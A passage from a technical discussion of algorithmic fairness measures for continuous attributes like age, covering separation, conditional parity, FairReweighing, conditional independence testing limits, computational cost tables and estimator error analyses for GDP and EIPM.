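*Ageing and Equality under the Law* (2021) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the law. It argues that a ban on age discrimination should cover only practices that show disrespect for people because of their age, not those that merely affect age groups differently. If that is right, dependence between age and score is not wrong in itself, but it could still be evidence of disrespect.

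The complete-lives argument weakens the case for equal scores at every age, but only when the rules are stable and the disadvantage at any one age is modest. It does not support differences by skin tone, because people do not pass through the whole range of skin tones, and it gives little support to differences by income, because many people are poor all their lives.

### Separation and conditional parity

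Someone who rejects the third premise needs a standard that allows justified differences and still rules out the rest. One such standard is separation, or independence among people with the same true outcome. For every range of scores B, age s and outcome y, it requires

P(Ŷ ∈ B | S = s, Y = y) = P(Ŷ ∈ B | Y = y).

A perfect model always satisfies separation, because its predictions equal the outcomes. In the hospital example, separation allows the model to find all 25 sick patients at age 75 and all five at age 40. *FairReweighing* uses separation rather than demographic parity for this reason.

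An accurate model can still violate separation if it is less informative at some ages. Suppose the score in the unequal-spread model is the true percentage chance that an applicant will repay. With a cut-off of 70, the lender accepts 40% of the older applicants who would repay and none of the young ones who would. Under separation, the young applicant whose record is too short therefore has grounds to complain.

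Conditional parity compares people who are alike in certain accepted factors, E, such as income and existing debts:

P(Ŷ ∈ B | S = s, E = e) = P(Ŷ ∈ B | E = e).

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) gives the example of a ranking that is correlated with gender only because gender is correlated with education, a legitimate factor for the task. This ranking would be unfair under demographic parity but not under conditional parity. A ranking that puts women below men with identical qualifications would be unfair under conditional parity.

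The choice of E largely determines the result. If E is empty, conditional parity is the same as demographic parity. If E contains every feature the model uses to calculate its score, the model passes automatically, however well those features reveal age. A lender can also permit a trend directly, for example by using GeDI's separate limits on each coefficient, but it must then justify the trend itself instead of the factors behind it.

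### When the outcome is itself unfair

A model can satisfy conditional parity or separation and still reproduce the effects of past injustice. Suppose employers avoid hiring people over 55, whose incomes fall as a result. A lender that treats income as an accepted factor can give these applicants low scores and still satisfy conditional parity. Or suppose the lender used to charge older borrowers higher interest rates, which caused more of them to default. A new model can then predict more defaults among older borrowers and still satisfy separation. The lender's records also contain no repayment outcomes for the people it refused.

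*FairReweighing* acknowledges that a model can satisfy separation and still inherit bias from human decisions recorded as the true outcome. It leaves experts in the relevant field to judge whether those outcomes are fair.

This is the best argument for requiring independence. The criterion uses neither outcomes nor accepted factors, so faults in them cannot affect it. But requiring independence also removes differences with innocent causes. Even when the cause was unjust, a higher score may be the wrong remedy. A loan that someone cannot repay makes her worse off, whatever the reason for her low income, and a longer repayment period might help her more.

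The disagreement depends on how the difference arose and whether the score is the right place to correct it. A lender can at least show which factors account for the difference. If applicants over 60 score 12 points lower than others, 9 points lower than others with similar debts, and 1 point lower than others with similar debts and incomes, then most of the dispute is about income.

### Conditional distance covariance

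To penalise violations of separation, Huang and Liu use a conditional version of distance covariance. At each outcome y, they compare the joint characteristic function of score and age with the product of the separate ones, using only people with that outcome. This gives a conditional distance covariance D²(y), which they average over the population with a weight a(y):

E[a(Y) × D²(Y)], with a(y) = 12 f(y)⁴,

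where f is the density of the outcome. The average is zero exactly when score and age are independent at every outcome.

When the outcome is yes or no, the lender can simply compute distance covariance among those who repaid and again among those who defaulted. When it is continuous, such as the amount lost on a loan, nobody else may have exactly the same outcome. The estimator then gives each applicant k a weight ω_k according to how close her outcome is to that of applicant u. If a_kl and b_kl are the distances between applicants k and l in score and in age, the estimate at u is

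D² ≈ Σ a_kl b_kl ω_k ω_l + (Σ a_kl ω_k ω_l)(Σ b_kl ω_k ω_l) − 2 Σ a_kl b_km ω_k ω_l ω_m.

The three terms have the same roles as in HSIC. The estimate converges to the true value if the bandwidth shrinks suitably as the sample grows.

Huang and Liu chose the weight f(y)⁴ to make computation easier, but it also makes the penalty less sensitive to unfairness at rare outcomes. An outcome with half the density of another gets one sixteenth of the weight, and is also averaged over fewer people. An insurer's largest claims are rare, so unfair predictions about the customers who make them add almost nothing to the penalty.

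### Conditional mutual information and FairReweighing

Mutual information also has a conditional version, I(Ŷ; S | Y), which is zero exactly under separation. It measures how much the score reveals about age when the outcome is already known. *FairReweighing* estimates it with two linear regressions that predict age, one from outcome and score together and the other from the outcome alone. If σ₁ and σ₂ are the typical sizes of their errors, and the errors follow bell curves, the estimate on the data used to fit them is

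Ĉ = log(σ₂ / σ₁).

If adding the score doesn't improve the prediction of age, the two errors are equal and Ĉ is zero. Like the unconditional version, the estimate detects only straight-line relationships.

The paper is inconsistent about the input to the second regression. Its formula for Ĉ requires the outcome, but its description of the regressions uses the score. Using the score would measure whether the outcome still depends on age among people with the same score, which is a different criterion. The results for two-valued attributes are somewhat reassuring, because Ĉ usually moved in the same direction as estimates from classifiers.

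To reduce the dependence, *FairReweighing* gives each training record the weight

W(s, y) = P(s) × P(y) / P(s, y).

Suppose 350 of 500 younger applicants repay, compared with 450 of 500 older ones. The weights are:

| | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Younger | 350 people, weight 1.14 | 150 people, weight 0.67 |
| Older | 450 people, weight 0.89 | 50 people, weight 2.00 |

After weighting, each age group counts as 400 people who repaid and 100 who defaulted, so age no longer predicts the outcome. For continuous variables, the method replaces the shares with densities. It estimates them by counting neighbours within a fixed radius or by kernel smoothing with a bandwidth of 0.2 standard deviations (about four years for the lender's applicants).

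The paper proves that a model trained on the weighted data satisfies separation on those data, assuming that the features are independent of the protected attribute among people with the same outcome. This guarantee is weak because, under that assumption, a model that left age out would satisfy separation without any weights. The lender's data also violate the assumption, because older people who repay have longer credit histories than young people who repay.

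The evidence for the method is therefore its experimental results. On Crimes, with the share of Black residents as the protected attribute, the method lowered Ĉ from 0.205 to 0.011 with neighbour counting and 0.013 with kernel smoothing. If we read Ĉ as a correlation between score and attribute after accounting for the outcome, it fell from about 0.58 to about 0.15. R² fell from 0.63 to about 0.53. Three other methods, none of which aims at separation, left Ĉ between 0.048 and 0.077, with R² between 0.47 and 0.55. Their accuracy figures are identical to those in the test with a binary race attribute, which suggests they were protecting that attribute instead of the continuous one.

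Another experiment on the Crimes dataset treated the shares of Black, white and Asian residents as protected attributes at the same time. The figures are averages over 20 random splits of the data into equal training and test sets.

| Training data | R² | Ĉ, Black share | Ĉ, white share | Ĉ, Asian share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 0.635 | 0.201 | 0.274 | 0.002 |
| Weighted, neighbour counting | 0.529 | 0.051 | 0.048 | 0.002 |
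| Weighted, kernel smoothing | 0.493 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.002 |

The weights removed most of the measured dependence on the Black and white shares, and there was already almost none on the Asian share. But more dependence on the Black share remained than when the method protected that attribute alone, perhaps because densities are harder to estimate with more variables. The table also reports dependence on each attribute separately, so it would not reveal unfairness that appears only in combinations of attributes.

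The tests on age are less informative because there was little dependence to remove in either dataset. On the German credit data, Ĉ fell from 0.012 to 0.004 and accuracy stayed at about 62%, below the 70% that comes from predicting that everyone is a good risk. On heart disease records, Ĉ fell from 0.008 to 0.005 and accuracy fell from 83.5% to 82.2%.

### The price of separation

*Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* studies how much accuracy a predictor loses, in general, by satisfying separation. It measures usefulness by I(Ŷ; Y), the information the prediction contains about the outcome, and unfairness by I(Ŷ; S | Y). The frontier is the greatest usefulness possible at each level of unfairness.

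If the lender may choose at random between two models and record which one it used, the frontier of usefulness against unfairness is concave. Using each model for half of the applicants gives the average of the two models' usefulness and unfairness. Each further equal reduction in unfairness therefore lowers usefulness by at least as much as the one before. The drawback is that two identical applicants can get different scores because the model is chosen at random.

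A second theorem shows when perfect separation must make a model less useful. Like *FairReweighing*, it assumes that the features and the protected attribute are independent given the outcome. It also assumes that every outcome is possible at every value of the attribute. Under these conditions, the most useful model with perfect separation is the best one that ignores the protected attribute. If using age would make predictions more useful, the lender must violate separation to get that gain. The result can fail when the assumptions don't hold. For example, if the outcome were age itself, a perfect prediction would satisfy separation and be as useful as possible.

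The theory covers continuous variables, but the experiments use categorical ones. On data from 45,000 bank customers, models lost little usefulness as unfairness fell, until unfairness was close to zero. Further reductions then made the models less useful quickly. A lender with a similar tradeoff could remove most of the unfairness with little loss of usefulness, but would have to decide whether removing the rest was worth the larger loss. The tradeoff will differ between datasets.

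Dividing age into bands makes the paper's estimator usable, but it increases the error from chance. With ten age bands, ten score bands and two outcomes, the paper's formula gives an average excess of about 0.08 nats for 1,000 applicants, twice as much as without conditioning on the outcome.

### Why separation is hard to test

An auditor may want to test whether a model satisfies separation, with at most a 5% chance of accusing a fair model. For a continuous outcome, no such test is useful without further assumptions. Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that if a test has a false-alarm rate of at most α for every continuous distribution in which Ŷ and S are independent given Y, then its chance of detecting any given violation is also at most α, at every sample size. With α set to 5%, the test is no better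 at detecting violations than accusing 5% of models at random.

The proof hides one variable inside another. Suppose an insurer's model predicts claims unfairly, and a customer aged 47 has claims of €1,250.37. Change the amount to €1,250.37000047, and do the same for every other customer, writing each one's age far along the decimals. The exact outcome now reveals age, so age cannot add anything to what the outcome already says about the prediction, and separation holds. Yet no amount has changed by even a millionth of a euro. A test with a 60% chance of detecting the original unfairness would have nearly the same chance of flagging the altered data, where it would be a false alarm. (Shah and Peters use binary digits, and add noise to keep the distributions continuous.)

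Demographic parity does not have this problem, because an auditor can test it with a permutation test, which shuffles scores among all applicants. To test separation, she would have to shuffle scores only among applicants with the same outcome, and when the outcome is continuous, there may be no two such applicants. The theorem requires only the conditioning variable, here the outcome, to be continuous, so it also applies when the protected attribute is binary, as in a comparison of men and women. If the outcome is whether the applicant repaid, the auditor can avoid the difficulty by testing those who repaid and those who did not separately.

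Rounding the outcome changes the hypothesis being tested, so it does not solve the problem. Suppose an insurer's predictions are perfect and claims rise with age. Among customers with claims between €1,000 and €2,000, older customers have higher claims and so higher predictions. A test within that band would find dependence on age, although the model satisfies separation exactly. Conditional parity has the same problem when an accepted factor, such as income, is continuous.

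The theorem limits tests, and does not prevent a penalty from reducing dependence. An auditor can also reply that the altered data are absurd. In real data, the average age of customers doesn't jump by decades when claims change by a millionth of a euro. If she assumes that such averages change smoothly, useful tests become possible. Shah and Peters propose one, the generalised covariance measure:

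1. Fit a regression that predicts age from the outcome, and another that predicts the score from the outcome.
2. For each person, multiply the two errors, or residuals, to get Rᵢ.
3. Compute T = √n × (mean of R) / (standard deviation of R).
4. Report a violation if T is too far from zero for a standard bell curve.

The false-alarm rate approaches the intended level if the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n and some milder conditions hold. The product shrinks fast enough if each error shrinks faster than 1/√n, which is possible when there is one outcome variable and the averages have no sudden jumps.

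Measuring every kind of dependence between the residuals can cause false alarms. Suppose age and score are independent among people with the same income, but both vary more at high incomes. Their residuals are then large for the same people, and so dependent, even though conditional parity holds. Ferrara describes an audit method for rankings, CONDOR, that removes the influence of accepted factors with kernels and applies distance correlation to what remains. Users of such a method need to check that it has removed differences in spread as well as in averages.

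The generalised covariance measure avoids this false alarm because it uses only the average product of the residuals, but this also limits what it can detect. It misses a model that overpredicts for older customers with small claims and underpredicts equally for those with large ones, because the errors cancel. It also misses the U-shaped pattern when that pattern is unrelated to the outcome. Shah and Peters extend the test to several variables by taking the largest value of |T| over all pairs. An auditor could therefore include the square of age, or indicators for particular age bands and score cut-offs. Each addition lets the test detect another kind of unfairness but raises the value of |T| needed to report a violation.

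## What the measures cost to compute

Training with a penalty requires computing the dependence measure many times. If the lender makes 200 passes over its 1,000 records in batches of 200, it computes the penalty 1,000 times for each λ it tries.

Big-O notation describes how the number of operations grows. O(n²), for example, means that it grows with the square of the number of people, n, so doubling n makes the computation take about four times as long. In the table, M is the number of grid points along each variable and d is the degree of a polynomial. The neural row assumes T = 50 rounds of training for two small networks with W = 4,000 weights in total. The last two columns give rough operation counts for M = 100 and d = 5, for the lender and for the Law School data from the Fair Bubble Sort experiments.

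| Measure | Growth | 1,000 people | 18,692 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise parity, by sorting | O(n log n) | 10,000 | 270,000 |
| GeDI and polynomial HGR | O(d²n) | 25,000 | 470,000 |
| GDP | O(Mn) | 100,000 | 1.9 million |
| HSIC and distance covariance, computed directly | O(n²) | 1 million | 349 million |
| HGR, density method | O(M²(M + n)) | 11 million | 188 million |
| HGR, neural networks | O(TWn) | 200 million | 3.7 billion |
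| EIPM, all data at once | O(n³) | 1 billion | 6.5 trillion |

Jiang and colleagues give the operation counts for GDP and the density method. The other counts follow from the formulas or algorithms. An operation in one row can take longer than an operation in another, so only large differences mean much. A count that grows slowly with n can still be large. The neural estimate's count grows only in proportion to n, but for the lender it is 200 times as large as HSIC's.

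### Where the counts come from

To estimate GDP, the lender chooses M ages. For each age, it averages the scores of all n applicants, weighting them by how close they are to that age. This takes M × n weights in total, and averaging the M gaps adds almost no computation. Using bins takes less computation because each applicant belongs to only one bin, so a single pass through the records is enough.

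The density method for HGR uses a grid of M ages by M scores. The density in each of the M² cells is a sum over n applicants, which takes M²n operations, and finding the singular values of the grid takes about M³ more, for a total of about M²(M + n). With M = 100, this is 110 times as many operations as GDP takes for the lender and about 100 times as many for the Law School data. The chi-squared bound doesn't need the singular values, but this only reduces the lender's count from 11 million to 10 million. The density method takes more operations than HSIC below about 10,000 people and fewer above.

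With two protected attributes, GDP needs 10,000 grid points and the density method needs a million cells. Adding a second attribute to a pairwise measure only slightly increases the time it takes to compute each distance.

EIPM requires a sum over all pairs of applicants, repeated for each applicant, hence n³. Kong and colleagues compute it in batches, and their published code builds an array with one entry for every combination of three people. For their batches of 1,024 people from Adult, the array has 1.07 billion entries and takes up 4.3 gigabytes at four bytes each. Multiplying the table of weights by the table of similarities first would give the same result with about the same number of multiplications, but would need only n × n tables. (The printed code also leaves out the square root in the formula for EIPM, so it averages squared distances.)

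Conditional distance covariance also takes about n³ operations when the outcome is continuous, because the lender has to repeat the pairwise sums at each applicant's outcome.

### Measured times

Giuliani and Lombardi timed three HGR penalties on a MacBook Pro with a 2.7 GHz dual-core processor, 8 GB of memory and no GPU. HGR-KB transforms both age and score with polynomials, while HGR-SK transforms one at a time. The table shows the average training time in seconds.

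| Dataset | No penalty | HGR-SK | HGR-KB | Neural HGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 32 | 38 | 70 | 88 |
| Crimes | 6 | 12 | 39 | 60 |
| Adult | 15 | 22 | 57 | 73 |

HGR-SK added 6 or 7 seconds, HGR-KB 33 to 42, and the neural penalty 54 to 58. The number of records hardly affected these times at this scale, since the penalties added about the same time on Adult as on Crimes, even though Adult has more than twenty times as many records.

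At each update, the neural penalty's networks started from their previous state and trained for 50 rounds instead of 1,000. With this shortcut, the penalty added 54 seconds on Crimes. If the extra time is proportional to the number of rounds, the full 1,000 would have added about 18 minutes.

HGR-SK is fast because transforming only one variable turns the problem into ordinary least squares. In a separate test, a least-squares solver computed HGR-SK nearly 100 times faster than a general-purpose optimiser. However, HGR-SK misses some patterns, and the models trained with it were slightly less fair as measured by HGR-KB. HGR-KB relies on the slower kind of optimiser, but this may not be necessary. Canonical correlation analysis also finds the two most highly correlated weighted sums, and it is quick for a few powers of age and score.

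Jiang and colleagues report that a GDP penalty, using either kernel smoothing or bins, took less than half the running time of adversarial training on average across the Adult and Crimes datasets. They used small two-layer networks. Some of that time presumably went into training the scoring model, which a faster penalty would not speed up.

### Sorting instead of comparing pairs

The 18,692 people in the Law School data form about 349 million ordered pairs. A table with one distance per pair takes 2.8 gigabytes at eight bytes per entry, and distance covariance and HSIC each need two tables of that size. Ferrara and colleagues therefore computed distance correlation and HSIC on a random sample of 8,000 people, which reduces each table to 64 million entries.

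For pairwise parity, sorting can count the pairs without visiting each one. The algorithm lists people by score, then re-sorts them by age, repeatedly merging sorted halves. When a person from the second half moves ahead of everyone remaining in the first, the algorithm adds all of those pairs to the count at once.

Correcting a ranking can take much longer than measuring it. The Law School ranking starts with φ = 0.85, which means that pairs ordered in one direction outnumber those ordered in the other by 15% of all pairs. Each swap in Fair Bubble Sort reduces this gap by two pairs, so full parity takes about 13 million swaps. The worst case is about n²/4 swaps.

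Distance covariance between two single numbers can also avoid the large tables. *Fast Computing for Distance Covariance* (2014) proves that O(n log n) operations are enough. The main step is to rewrite the product of two distances without absolute values:

|Sᵢ − Sⱼ| × |Ŷᵢ − Ŷⱼ| = cᵢⱼ (Sᵢ − Sⱼ)(Ŷᵢ − Ŷⱼ).

Here cᵢⱼ is 1 if the older of the two people has the higher score and −1 if the younger one does. Multiplying out the brackets leaves four sums over j for each person i, with terms cᵢⱼ, cᵢⱼSⱼ, cᵢⱼŶⱼ and cᵢⱼSⱼŶⱼ. The sorting method that counts pairs can also compute these sums. *A fast algorithm for computing distance correlation* (2018) presents another O(n log n) algorithm, which ran faster than earlier ones in the paper's tests.

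Position in a ranking and the protected attribute are both single numbers, so Ferrara and colleagues could have computed distance correlation for all 18,692 people. The shortcut doesn't work for HSIC with a Gaussian kernel, because the kernel has no absolute values to rewrite. It also doesn't apply directly to several protected attributes at once, so the 2018 paper suggests projecting the data onto random directions, which turns each list of attributes into a single number.

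### Batches

Most training methods avoid large tables by computing the penalty on one batch at a time. Huang and Liu give the limited memory of graphics processors as the reason. With batches of b people, a pairwise measure takes about nb operations per pass over the data instead of n². For the lender, batches of 200 reduce the count from 1 million to 200,000 for HSIC, and from 1 billion to 40 million for EIPM.

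Estimates from small batches are noisier, and some are also too high on average. The standard estimate of distance covariance is never negative, so it averages above zero even when the true value is zero. If age and score are independent and both follow bell curves, the average estimate from a batch of 200 is about as large as the population value for a correlation of 0.14. Averaging over many batches reduces the noise but not this bias.

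Lee and colleagues avoid the bias by U-centring the distance tables, which means adjusting the divisors used in centring and leaving out each person's distance from herself. The estimate then averages zero when the variables are independent, so it must sometimes be negative. For the four applicants in the earlier example, the standard estimate is 25 and the U-centred one is about −67. Across all ways of assigning the same scores to these applicants, the U-centred estimates average exactly zero.

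*Deep Fair Learning* (2025) also uses an unbiased estimate and describes it as convenient for training in batches. The same correction isn't available for HGR, which involves a maximum, or for EIPM, which involves a square root. Averaging either measure over batches generally gives a different result from computing it on all the data.

Batches can also leave out small groups. If five of the lender's 1,000 applicants are over 85, about a third of random batches of 200 contain none of them, and another 41% contain only one. A batch with none gives the penalty no direct information about how the model scores people over 85. If there is only one, we can't tell from the batch whether a low score reflects that applicant's age or finances.

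### Random features and partial tables

Random features reduce the computation that kernel measures need on large datasets. The Gaussian similarity of two ages s and s′ is the average of cos(ω(s − s′)) over randomly drawn frequencies ω. The lender can draw 50 frequencies, compute sin(ωs) and cos(ωs) for each applicant's age at every frequency, and do the same for the scores. HSIC is then approximately a constant times the sum of the squared covariances between the age features and the score features.

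For the Law School data, this cuts the number of multiplications from 349 million to about 187 million and shrinks each table from 349 million entries to 1.9 million. For a million people, it is about 100 times faster. However, the result depends on the random draw. A finite set of waves also can't distinguish every pair of distributions, so an estimate of zero no longer implies independence, even with unlimited data. The randomized dependence coefficient applies the same idea to HGR.

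The projection method of Störck and colleagues takes O(mn³) operations for m steps, because each step inverts an n × n matrix. They chose census data from Montana, one of the smaller state datasets, to keep the computation manageable. They also tested the Nyström method, which approximates the inverse using a sample of the matrix's rows and columns. At several sample sizes on the Crimes dataset, its trade-offs between error and fairness stayed close to those of the exact method. The full matrix still has to fit in memory, and they suggest random features as a possible way around this.

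A speedup without approximation also looks possible. Each step subtracts a matrix with entries uᵢuⱼ/‖w‖², and the Sherman-Morrison formula updates an inverse after such a change in about n² operations. Only the first inversion would then take about n³ operations, although rounding errors could build up over many steps.

### Are HGR and mutual information intractable?

Jiang and colleagues argue for GDP partly by calling HGR and mutual information intractable. HGR estimators are not intractable in the usual computer science sense, which is that no known method can solve large cases in a reasonable time. By the paper's count, the computation needed for the density method grows only in proportion to n once the grid is fixed.

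More computing power cannot give the exact value of either measure from 1,000 records, because both are properties of the whole population's distribution. The same is true of GDP, so this limitation is not specific to these measures.

HGR is also hard to compute because its definition requires a search over all possible pairs of functions, which is why Giuliani and Lombardi call its exact value uncomputable. But the search is easy for some known distributions, such as those with only a few ages and scores. For a sample in which no two people have the same age, HGR is always 1, so finding it takes no work but the result is useless.

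Approximations can be quick to compute. HGR-SK added only a few seconds of training on a laptop, and mutual information between age bands and score bands takes a single pass through the records. A stronger objection than computing time is that these estimates can differ widely from the population value and, as the HGR estimates for Crimes did, from one another.

Some estimates are practical for an audit but not for training. Kong and colleagues say that mutual information would be computationally difficult to estimate during training, but they measure it in finished models with a standard routine from scikit-learn, a free software library. The routine counts each person's near neighbours, so a tiny change in a score usually leaves the estimate unchanged. A neural network therefore cannot use the estimate to learn which way to move the scores, however quickly the routine runs.

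## How accurately the measures can be estimated

An estimate that is quick to compute can still be far from the population value. Suppose the lender approves half of its applicants at every age, so the true GDP of its decisions is zero. It sorts 1,000 applicants into ten age bands of 100 and compares the approval rates. By chance, some bands will have a rate of 46% and others 55%. GDP averages the absolute differences between each band's rate and the overall rate, so positive and negative differences don't cancel, and the estimate averages about 0.04. With a hundred bands of ten applicants, it averages about 0.125. If each band held only one applicant, every band's rate would be 0% or 100% and the estimate would be 0.5, the highest possible value.

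For a fair model with approval rate p and B equal bands, the average estimate is roughly

0.8 × √(p(1 − p)(B − 1)/n).

Halving this bias takes four times as many applicants. A GDP of 0.04 is not negligible. A model has the same GDP if its approval rates for the younger and older halves of the applicants differ by 8 percentage points. Kernel smoothing also biases the estimate upward. A Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 5 years averages over about as many people as an 18-year band, and it gives about 0.02 for the fair model.

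The bias depends on the true gap, so the lender cannot correct the estimate by subtracting 0.04. If a band's true approval rate is 10 points above the overall rate, a chance error of about 5 points rarely reverses the sign of the gap. Upward and downward errors then nearly cancel, so the estimated gap averages 10.1 points. DPVar is easier to correct, because chance adds a predictable amount to each squared gap. For GDP, the lender can use a permutation test to see how large an estimate chance alone would produce.

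### Four kinds of guarantee

When researchers write that an estimator has guarantees, they can mean any of four things:

- An estimator is consistent if it gets as close as we like to the true value as the sample grows. This tells the lender nothing about 1,000 applicants.
- A convergence rate describes how fast the error shrinks. If the error is proportional to n^(−1/2), halving it takes four times as many people. At n^(−2/5) it takes 5.7 times as many, and at n^(−1/3) eight times. A rate leaves out the constant, so it does not give the error for any particular sample.
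- A finite-sample confidence bound does give a number. For example, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95% probability that the approval rate among 1,000 applicants is within 4.3 percentage points of the population rate.
- A bound for trained models remains valid when the lender has used the same data to choose the model.

The 4.3-point bound applies to a model that the lender fixed before looking at the data. If the lender compares a million candidate models and keeps the one with the best figures, it needs a bound that holds for all of them at once, which is 9.4 points. A neural network has infinitely many possible settings, so proving such a bound requires grouping similar networks and counting the groups. This count is called a covering number.

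Overfitting of this kind is common. For example, the models that Giuliani and colleagues trained to meet a GeDI limit exceeded it on new communities. An auditor can avoid the problem by testing the finished model on records not used in training, where a confidence bound for a fixed model is enough. Such a bound is not enough for a training penalty, because training changes the model in response to the estimate.

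### Blur and noise

A kernel estimate of the average score at age s is a weighted average of everyone's scores:

m̂(s) = Σ Ŷᵢ K((Sᵢ − s)/h) / Σ K((Sᵢ − s)/h).

K is a function such as the bell curve, which gives most weight to people close to age s, and h is the bandwidth. The estimate is biased because the window mixes age s with other ages. This flattens peaks and fills in dips, and it pulls the estimate towards the scores on whichever side of the window has more people. If the curve of average scores and the density of ages are both smooth, the bias is proportional to h². The estimate also has variance because the window contains a limited number of people. The variance is proportional to 1/(nh), divided by the density of people at age s.

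The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, or

a × h⁴ + b/(nh)

for some constants a and b. A narrow window reduces the blur but increases the noise. The best compromise is a bandwidth proportional to n^(−1/5), which makes the squared error proportional to n^(−4/5).

At most ages, bins blur the average score more than a kernel does. Suppose average scores fall by half a point per year. A band from 60 to 70 describes its 60-year-olds by the average for 65, which is 2.5 points too low. A kernel centred on 60 includes people of 55 as well as 65, and their deviations cancel. The worst error within a bin is proportional to its width h, so the squared error is proportional to h², compared with h⁴ for a kernel. The best bin width is then proportional to n^(−1/3), and the squared error to n^(−2/3).

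### The theorem for GDP

Jiang and colleagues present a theorem that extends these rates to GDP itself, giving a mean squared error of order n^(−2/3) with bins and n^(−4/5) with a kernel. If the sample grew a thousandfold, the typical error would fall by a factor of 10 with bins and about 16 with a kernel.

The proof has a gap. The theorem assumes that the curve of average scores is "smooth" and satisfies a Lipschitz condition, which limits how steep the curve can be. The kernel part of the proof also uses second derivatives of this curve and of the density of ages. At one point it replaces a squared bias of order h² with one of order h⁴ without justification, although h² is larger when h is small. With the Lipschitz condition alone, the argument gives n^(−2/3) for kernels too, and their advantage disappears. The faster rate for the curve is standard if the second derivatives exist and are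 bounded, which may be what "smooth" means in the theorem.

The estimator also gives too little weight to ages near the ends of the range, because it weights the gap at each age by a kernel estimate of the density of ages. At 18, half of the kernel lies below the youngest applicant, so the estimated density is only half of the true one. With evenly spread ages and a bandwidth of 5 years, the calculation leaves out more than 5% of the population's weight, all of it near the two ends. This alone would lower the U-shaped model's estimated GDP from 9.2 points to about 8.2. The loss is proportional to h, not h², so it can prevent the estimator from reaching the faster rate. The lender can avoid the loss by averaging the estimated gap over its actual applicants.

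The theorem also overstates the error from binning, because it gives only upper limits. In a band where the average score stays on one side of the overall mean, the gap for the whole band equals the average of the gaps within it. With unlimited data, binning therefore lowers the GDP only in bands where the average score crosses the overall mean. Ten equal bands would give the U-shaped model a GDP of 9.22 points, compared with a true value of 9.24. Bands can still hide a narrow dip, as they did for applicants aged 60 to 65, but for broad patterns the main problem is noise, which also affects kernels.

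Jiang and colleagues tested the bin and kernel estimators on two artificial distributions whose true GDP was about 0.40 and 0.02. The bin estimate's accuracy depended heavily on bin width, while the kernel estimate was much less sensitive to bandwidth. With the best width found for each method, the kernel estimate's error also fell faster as the sample grew. In tests with 1,000 records, the kernel estimate was more accurate for every mean and covariance they tried. The choice of kernel hardly affected the main results, although a Gaussian kernel estimated the curve of average scores less accurately than two alternatives.

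These tests support kernel smoothing under favourable conditions. The average prediction was a straight line in one distribution and a gentle curve in the other, so smoothing had little detail to blur. Finding the width with the smallest error also requires the true GDP, which the lender doesn't know. Because both distributions had some dependence, the main tests don't measure how far above zero the estimates would be for a fair model.

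### Estimating EIPM

EIPM is harder to analyse than GDP because, at each age, it involves a maximum over a class 𝒱 of test functions. Kong and colleagues prove a convergence result under four assumptions:

- The kernel that smooths over age is symmetric and bounded, and has a finite variance.
- The density of the protected attribute stays between two positive limits, so no age is extremely rare.
- The joint density of features and attribute has a bounded second derivative with respect to the attribute. It need not be smooth in the features.
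- The bandwidth γ shrinks as the sample grows, but slowly enough that nγ, and with it the number of people in each window, keeps growing.

Once n is large enough, the error is then below c × ε with probability at least 1 − 4/n, where

ε = γ² + (log n/√(nγ)) × √(1 + log N).

The γ² term is the error from smoothing, and the rest is sampling noise. N is a covering number, the number of functions needed to approximate every function in 𝒱 to within √(γ/n). With the best bandwidth and a fixed N, the error is of order n^(−2/5) up to a logarithmic factor, which is the usual rate for a kernel estimate of a smooth curve.

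The assumption about the density implies that the attribute has a limited range, and the proof does not account for the ends of that range, where windows are one-sided. This omission is probably harmless because the blur near the ends, which is of order γ, affects only a share of people of order γ and so adds about γ² to the average.

The theorem limits the error with a given probability, but the limit is too loose to be useful in practice except as a convergence rate. If the attribute runs from 0 to 1, the constant c in the proof is greater than 6. For 1,000 people and a single test function, the limit is then nearly 3, although EIPM with a Gaussian kernel never exceeds 1.5.

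Kong and colleagues emphasise that the rate does not depend on the representation's dimension, because the estimator smooths only over age. However, the covering number N can grow quickly with the dimension, so the formula supports this claim less well than it seems to. For the class of test functions they use, a more direct argument is that the squared noise in a weighted average of kernel functions is at most the sum of the squared weights, whatever the dimension.

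A second theorem shows that any trained encoder with an estimated EIPM of at most δ has a true EIPM of at most δ + cε, where ε now also includes the covering number of the set of encoders training could produce. With enough data, training therefore cannot produce an encoder whose estimate is low only because of flaws in the estimator. Penalties based on lower bounds for mutual information lack this protection, because the bound can stay below the true value even with unlimited data.

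The sample may need to be very large, though. The logarithm of the covering number grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights in the network, and the encoder for Adult has several thousand weights. With Adult's 32,561 training records, the error bound is still several times the greatest possible EIPM. The theorem also applies to an estimate from the whole sample, whereas training uses batches.

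#### A test with 100 people

Kong and colleagues compared their estimator with binning on simulated samples of 100 people, in which one of two features had a correlation of 0.4 with the protected attribute. The representation was a weighted sum of the two features. They used three sets of weights, for which their formulas give a true EIPM of about 0.06, 0.10 and 0.13. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) over 100 samples.

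| Estimator | True value 0.06 | True value 0.10 | True value 0.13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bins | 0.034 | 0.040 | 0.037 |
| 3 bins | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.041 |
| 4 bins | 0.062 | 0.049 | 0.045 |
| Kernel, bandwidth 0.3 | 0.058 | 0.046 | 0.041 |
| Kernel, bandwidth 0.5 | 0.028 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| Kernel, bandwidth 0.7 | 0.018 | 0.032 | 0.038 |

The paper's conclusion that its estimator is better by a large margin holds with a bandwidth of 0.5. With 0.3, the estimator did worse than two bins in all three cases, and with 0.7 it did slightly worse in one. The paper compared the best number of bins with the best bandwidth, and choosing these requires knowing the true value.

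More bins raised the estimates on average, although the researchers had expected less bias and more variance. As with the fair lender's approval rates, the likely reason is that each bin's difference from the whole sample counts as positive, so the extra noise from smaller bins raises the estimate. The test also falls outside the theorem's assumptions because the protected attribute followed a bell curve, whose density approaches zero in the tails.

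Another test used representations with up to ten dimensions. At ten dimensions, the true EIPM was about 0.05. As the sample grew from 100 to 300 people, the typical error fell from 0.028 to 0.006 for the recommended kernel estimator with a bandwidth of 0.7, and from 0.044 to 0.019 for two bins. A rival method that estimates the density of the representation had an error of about 0.047 at both sample sizes, almost as large as the EIPM itself. With a bandwidth of 0.3, however, the kernel estimator's error was 0.045 even with 300 people.

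### Distance covariance and HSIC

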